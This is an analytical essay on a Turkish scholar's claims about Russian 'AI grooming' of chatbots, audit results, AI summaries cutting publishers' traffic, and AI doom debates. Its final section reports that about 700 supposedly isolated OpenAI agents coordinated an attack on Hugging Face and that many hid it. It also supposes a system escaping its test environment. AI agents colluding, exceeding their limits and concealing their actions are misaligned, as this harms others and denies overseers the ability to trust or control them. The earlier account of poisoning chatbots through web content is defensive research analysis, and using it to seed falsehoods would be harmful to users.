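Saka says the manipulation happens "where the model learns". A falsehood can get into a chatbot's answers this way if developers include it in the model's training text. But a chatbot can also pick it up while searching the web, and most of NewsGuard's direct evidence is about web searches. A citation usually comes from a search, because a model does not keep a reliable record of which training page its information came from.

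The dates also suggest that the chatbot used search. It said that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had reportedly burned an effigy of Trump, and cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez published their audit for NewsGuard two weeks later, on 6 March. Developers normally take months to train and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a web search.

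A later NewsGuard audit of controversial news in general links live search to more false answers. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions in August 2024 and repeated false claims in 18 per cent of cases. A year later, when they searched the live web for current events, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35 per cent of cases.

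This weakens Saka's claim that correction comes too late. Only developers can remove something a model has absorbed, by retraining or adjusting it, but search results can change within hours, and fact-checkers can add to them.

Training may still be a problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Saka also describes a subtler effect than individual lies, "a world that has been bent slightly". Audits like NewsGuard's can't detect this effect because they start from claims already proved false, and a model could give a slanted picture of a war using only true sentences. Researchers could look for it by switching off web search and comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing.

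### Grooming or a lack of good sources

Alyukov and colleagues found much less repetition of false claims than NewsGuard had. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers referred to a site in the Pravda network, but only four used it to support the falsehood.

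They blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material. All 34 references came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones they wrote themselves about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming worked, the references should have been spread across all kinds of questions.

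That doesn't quite follow, because someone who floods the web should expect to do best where few others are writing, so this pattern also fits successful grooming. An invented event is also almost by definition a data void, since few reporters will have written about it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of what other media cover, so it doesn't seem to be looking for gaps. This is a fair point about the network's intentions, but a user who gets a false answer is misled either way. Their sample was also small, with only three questions on well-covered topics, and they asked everything in English.

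*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions built from topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of its 128 answers, though many of these answers included a warning or a rebuttal. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated it (roughly 34 per cent of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28 per cent (roughly 20 per cent of all its answers).

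One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral once answered yes, with no warning. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said that it could find no independent confirmation.

Other tests in 2026 gave less alarming results. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) ("Study"), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent refuted them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found that chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did worse, but still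 pushed back in most cases.

The gap between 5 per cent and 70 per cent arises mainly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. Saka is right that manipulators are trying to reach the public through AI systems and sometimes succeed. The danger is greatest on obscure subjects and in the first days of a false story, before anyone has published a rebuttal.

### What fact-checkers can still do

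If that is the danger, publishing quickly and covering claims that seem too obscure to check both matter more than they did. A short page that answers a question people are likely to type gives a chatbot a better source to find. Such a page may not be enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

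Fact-checkers can also check chatbots' answers, as Full Fact and NPR did. They would need to ask each question several times. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact. A tool like Demeç Kontrolü could help, since picking out checkable sentences in a chatbot's answer is much like picking them out of a speech.

Blocking known propaganda sites may do little to stop AI models from repeating false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to be conclusive. The Pravda network also keeps adding new addresses, and the same stories are available from the Russian outlets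 it copies. NewsGuard sells AI companies a service to protect their models from foreign influence operations. Fact-checkers could earn money in the same way, but they would then have a commercial interest in the size of the threat, as NewsGuard does.

Another reason for Turkish organisations to run their own tests is that chatbots may draw on different sources when asked in Turkish. In 2026 NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, in Mandarin, how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek falsely claimed that more than a third of the population had signed, citing the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A test run only in English could miss an error like that, and Teyit is better placed than an American company to test chatbots in Turkish.

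## AI-generated answers, news readers and the power of AI companies

Saka would object to AI-generated answers even if nobody tried to plant lies in them. His TEDxAtakum talk in Samsun covered AI grooming, but its broader subject was what happens to a society when people put their questions to a machine, even when it answers correctly.

Saka told the audience that when he began blogging in 2004, a search returned ten blue links. Users chose one and could see whether the source was a newspaper, a blog or a forum. Today, he said, the same search often returns one confident paragraph with its sources in small print. He compared the search engine to a map and the AI assistant to a guide, and said that people who trust a guide stop looking at the map. He argued that this also weakens shared reality, because each person has a separate guide that answers in private, and people no longer hear the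 same news and argue about it.

### Who still opens the sources

Saka cites a July 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, as evidence that people follow fewer links when a search engine gives them an AI summary. People clicked through to another site on 8 per cent of visits when a summary appeared above the search results, compared with 15 per cent when there was none. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1 per cent of visits.

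About 80 out of 1,000 visits with a summary led to another site, compared with 150 out of 1,000 without one. About ten of the visits with a summary led to a source inside it. Even if those ten are added to the 80, other sites received 40 per cent fewer visits when a summary appeared.

The summary may not have caused the whole difference, because Google decides which searches get one, and the two groups of searches are not alike. Someone who asks why the lira fell will probably get a summary and may need only a sentence, while someone who types the name of a newspaper wants its site and will click through to it whatever else Google shows. A fairer test would show or hide the summary at random for the same kinds of search.

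The figures also cast doubt on Saka's account of the past. Of the 1,000 visits without a summary, about 850 led to no other site either. Readers who carefully compared several links were probably a minority well before AI summaries.

People may stop at the summary for reasons other than trust. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, attributes the turn to AI more to convenience than to trust, according to Anka Haber's *Yapay zeka haber tüketimini dönüştürüyor* (2026) ("AI is transforming news consumption"). Aspen Digital likewise reports that people keep using chatbots for news although most say they don't fully trust them. Telling them to be more sceptical will have a limited effect, since many already are.

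### What publishers lose

Saka treats the missing clicks as a matter of civic habit, but publishers also lose income when readers don't click. On 25 November 2026 the Reuters Institute published an assessment of that month's JournalismAI Festival. Anka Haber reports that it lists falling traffic from other platforms, lost advertising and a fragmented audience among the industry's problems. According to the assessment, publishers also risk becoming more dependent on the technology companies that control distribution, revenue and relationships with readers. In six countries with comparable data, weekly use of generative AI rose from 34 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, and the most common purpose was getting information.

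Publishers' search traffic had fallen by about a third in 2025, and news executives the institute surveyed for its 2026 forecast expected to lose another 43 per cent within three years. If they are right, a site that once received 100 visits from search will receive about 38.

AI summaries are only one reason readers are leaving publishers' sites. According to Aspen Digital, the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found for the first time that social media and video were a bigger source of news worldwide than publishers' platforms, and that chatbots were a growing part of the shift. Many readers had therefore moved from newspapers' sites to social media feeds before they asked a chatbot about the news.

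Erica Osher of the American public broadcaster NPR argued at the festival that when publishers lose visits, they also lose contact with readers. In the Reuters Institute's *Five things we learned at Newsrewired 2026 about the future of news* (2026), a speaker named Eeman says that publishers get less credit for their work when search engines redesign their pages around AI.

Publishers can try to sell licences to AI companies. Tami Hoffman of The Guardian wants such deals to cover payment, control over content, attribution and permission. But publishers have little bargaining power if AI companies can get similar material for free. One speaker in the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) pointed out that research and press releases are free online, and that some people may not be able to tell them from journalism. This weakens the position of Turkish outlets that mostly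 publish rewritten press releases and agency copy. Outlets with exclusive reporting have more to sell, but also more to lose, because an AI summary can reveal the main finding of an investigation that took months.

This point would strengthen Saka's talk. An AI system can summarise a court hearing only if somebody attended it and wrote about it. If AI answers take away the income that pays for such reporting, people will have fewer facts to share, however carefully they check their sources.

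### Did newspapers give readers a shared page?

In Turkey, the idea that newspaper readers once shared the same news is partly nostalgia. Readers of a pro-government paper and an opposition paper could come away with very different ideas of what had happened the day before. Most of the media is now under government influence, so citizens get much of the same news but have little freedom to contest it in those outlets.

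Still, anyone could buy the other side's newspaper and see what it told its readers, and a columnist could quote a rival's front page and attack it. Normally, only the user sees a chatbot's answer, so a chatbot can give thousands of people a misleading answer without any opponent seeing it. Saka's argument works best in this form because it doesn't assume that everybody once agreed.

It is less clear how much the private answers differ. In Cyprus, Saka said that two people in the same city could ask the same question and get subtly different framings without knowing it. That can happen by chance, as Mistral showed when its eight answers about one Ukrainian village varied. To demonstrate personalisation, researchers would have to show that answers vary more between users than when one user repeats the question.

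Saka also makes nearly the opposite complaint in *AI Translation and Linguistic Colonialism* (Saka, 2026), a talk to translators, where he warns that models flatten local expressions and irony into "average" and "safe" language. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, they may end up with more in common than newspaper readers had. Both complaints could be true if many slightly different answers draw on the same narrow set of sources, but then the narrow sourcing is the more serious problem.

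AI-generated answers may also divide people by political camp. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes using the answer engine on Donald Trump's Truth Social for a few hours. Apart from one reference to Time, the engine cited no mainstream media, only outlets such as Fox and The Epoch Times. Its users do get news in common, much as readers of a partisan newspaper do.

Charlie Beckett, who heads the JournalismAI project at the London School of Economics, is more optimistic. Worsfold (2026), in *Journalism and AI*, reports him telling a meeting of European journalists that the public had never had more choice of sources. He is right about the choice, but that doesn't answer Saka, because people can have thousands of sources and still open none of them, or each open entirely different ones.

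### Turkey written in English

Saka told the audience in Samsun that English dominates online writing, so "the machine's Turkey is often a Turkey written in English." If outsiders wrote most of the text about Samsun that a model was trained on, the model will probably describe the city as they do.

In a talk to translators in March 2026, Saka said that about 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English, as was about 90 per cent of the training text for Meta's LLaMA 2. He added that models trained this way tend to work internally in English and translate outwards, which gives their Turkish a "foreign accent". More than three quarters of the main tests for language models are designed for English, so developers may not notice when a model does badly in Turkish.

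These are old models, and even a small share of the training text can be a large amount. One per cent of a trillion words is ten billion words, which is enough to learn good grammar, though perhaps not enough to learn much about one Black Sea town. Many products can also search Turkish websites before they answer.

Saka's best-known example shows that models pick up prejudices from text, but it leaves open whether they portray Turkey from a foreign perspective. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", and for years Google Translate rendered it as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. That stereotype isn't specific to English, and a system trained only on Turkish writing could have learned it too.

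Reporters at the Turkish news agency ANKA get usable drafts in the agency's style from ChatGPT, so the chatbot's written Turkish is good enough for routine news. But fluency is a poor guide to local knowledge. Researchers could test this knowledge by asking models the same questions in Turkish and English about Samsun's history, regional idioms and disputed events, and having local people mark the answers. Saka's talks give examples, not results from such a test, so his claim is plausible but untested.

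Training models on more Turkish text would not necessarily make their accounts of Turkey fairer. If most of the country's large outlets are close to the government, a model trained on more of their text may reproduce more of the government's version of events. Saka recognises this problem and asks of the models, "Whose Turkish do they represent?"

### Three remedies

Saka ended the Samsun talk by recommending three habits. The first is to ask who wrote each ready-made answer and to click the source. "Join the 1%," he writes. This is good advice for an individual, but it won't rescue publishers. By Pew's figures, people would have to click sources inside summaries seven or eight times as often as they do now to make up the difference in visits.

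His second remedy is to publish local knowledge in Turkish by recording it, digitising city archives and writing for Wikipedia. This could work quite quickly on obscure subjects, where one good page may be the only source a chatbot finds. Like the Pravda network, it tries to influence chatbots' answers by publishing more text for them to draw on, but in Saka's version the writers are open about who they are and try to write what is true.

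In *There Is No Neutral Machine*, Saka (2026) offers Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as a model. He reports that it asked its community for recordings, and more than 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build a speech recognition system for te reo Māori, the Māori language, that was 92 per cent accurate. OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 73 per cent on the same test. A special licence keeps the data under the community's control, and Te Hiku turned away an American translation company that wanted voice data.

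Saka asks, "Why not Samsun?" One reason is that Te Hiku's policy conflicts with his advice. The broadcaster kept its recordings from the large AI companies, whereas anyone can copy a Turkish Wikipedia article. If Samsun publishes its archive openly, popular chatbots can use it, but the city loses control of the material. Following Te Hiku would let the city keep control but do nothing to improve the answers most people get. Te Hiku also built a transcription tool, a much narrower project than a system that answers questions about a country.

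The third remedy is public debate about what data companies train their models on, who oversees them, and whom they answer to when they are wrong. Saka compares these systems to infrastructure such as water, electricity and roads. In Cyprus, he had made more specific proposals, including audits of training data, independent audits of AI systems used for news, and disclosure of data sources and known faults, similar to nutrition labels. He also wanted a larger role for public media. These measures are the most promising part of his programme because they put the burden on companies rather than on each reader. In Turkey, though, an auditor or public broadcaster would need to be independent of the government as well as the technology companies.

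### What Saka says about the companies

In Cyprus, Saka said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations now effectively hold the power to define what counts as credible. Readers can identify a newspaper's editors and blame them for what it publishes, but an AI company may not be able to explain why its product gave a particular answer, and rewording the question may change the answer.

His keynote "Whose Truth Gets Optimized?" sets out the theory behind this criticism. Saka uses "epistemic colonialism" to mean that AI systems treat English-language and Western institutional ideas of evidence and expertise as the default. He calls the body of training text an "algorithmic canon" because it gives some works authority and leaves others out, as a list of great books does, though few people can see what it contains. In the translation talk, he blames the combined effect of available data,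 market logic and engineering decisions rather than alleging a plot.

Saka rejects the word "bias" because it implies a neutral norm, which he thinks does not exist. This is a problem for his work on AI grooming, which depends on being able to call the Pravda network's stories false. He can resolve it by separating whether a claim is true from how material is selected. Whether Zelensky banned an app has a correct answer, though there may be no neutral way to decide how many paragraphs a history of Cyprus should give each side.

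In his May keynote, "There Is No Neutral Machine", Saka turns to what the social sciences can find out about such systems. One of his examples is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It found that commercial face analysis systems scored above 90 per cent overall, but had error rates of up to 34 per cent for darker-skinned women. Saka says that purely technical evaluation could not detect this, yet Buolamwini and Gebru found it by counting errors, as engineers do, separately for each group. His better point is that someone first had to think of comparing the groups.

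In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high risk. Saka presents the investigation as a success for social science, but it is also a good argument for paying reporters to investigate AI.

Saka is less convincing when he says that generative AI can never acquire tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, such as a teacher's sense of a classroom. Most people can't state the rules of their own grammar, yet language models learned to write from examples. He makes a stronger case for a limit in a summer 2026 blog post, "The Knowledge Not Yet Written". He grants that AI summarises the written record better than any scholar and argues that this makes ethnography matter more. The same argument applies to reporters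 covering a protest that nobody has yet described.

Saka is also critical of Turkish AI. The T3 AI project comes from the T3 Foundation and the defence company Baykar, and its stakeholders include state institutions and major media organisations. Saka asks whether such a project gives Turkish speakers control over their language or merely concentrates power in different hands. When another Turkish model, Turna, went online, its answers reminded many people of the scandals around Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Saka had not followed the launch and asked ChatGPT to research it.

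His chapter "Localizing the AI" approaches the subject from the perspective of people with little power over it. It appears in Udupa and Hervik's *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the part on making and adapting AI, not the one on coloniality and bias. An earlier conference abstract, *Negotiating local knowledge with the AI*, apparently describes the same research, on leading Turkish NGOs caught between large technology companies and government policy. The initial finding was that the NGOs cared more about expanding their data sets than about bias. This seems at odds with the keynotes, in which the content of the data matters most, but an organisation with hardly any usable local data may need to get more first.

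### Warnings of catastrophe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he worried about later models that might improve themselves.

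Saka responded with a post, *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (Saka, 2026), whose title is its thesis. After a few lines he introduces "an in-depth report curated by Perplexity", an AI search tool, but the text that follows is written in the first person, in the voice of a media scholar. It is hard to tell who wrote it, the same question Saka raised about an answer in Samsun. He published the argument under his name, so it is fair to treat it as a position he endorses.

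The post accepts that the people giving these warnings may be sincere, but objects that the warnings advertise AI as enormously powerful, help companies influence regulation and draw attention away from present harms. It notes that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for licensing and within days threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act. It adds that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution in the same week that the company released GPT-6 Astra. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes much the same case.

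In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing it in 2013, before his company existed. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so people with a commercial interest can offer reassurance too.

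The survey records researchers' guesses, which could all be wrong, but it shows that the fear is not just company marketing. A commercial motive also does not make a warning false. Saka accepts this elsewhere when he relies on NewsGuard's audit of chatbots, even though NewsGuard sells protection against the threat it measured. He could apply the same standard to Anthropic and ask how good the evidence is.

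Saka's own post contains some of that evidence. In summer 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and many tried to hide what they had done. Saka calls this the strongest evidence the pessimists have, but treats it as a problem of governance and engineering, not "machine malevolence". But a much more capable system that escaped its test environment could cause a catastrophe without malevolence, by pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it.

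Alexander's reply does little to refute Saka's point about effects. A sincere warning can still help a company raise money, and a licensing law can still keep out its smaller rivals. Researchers could track news coverage before and after Coxon's resignation to see whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about lost reporting or neglected languages. The two concerns need not compete over policy, because independent auditors with access to AI companies could check both what goes into a model's training text and whether its agents stay inside their tests.
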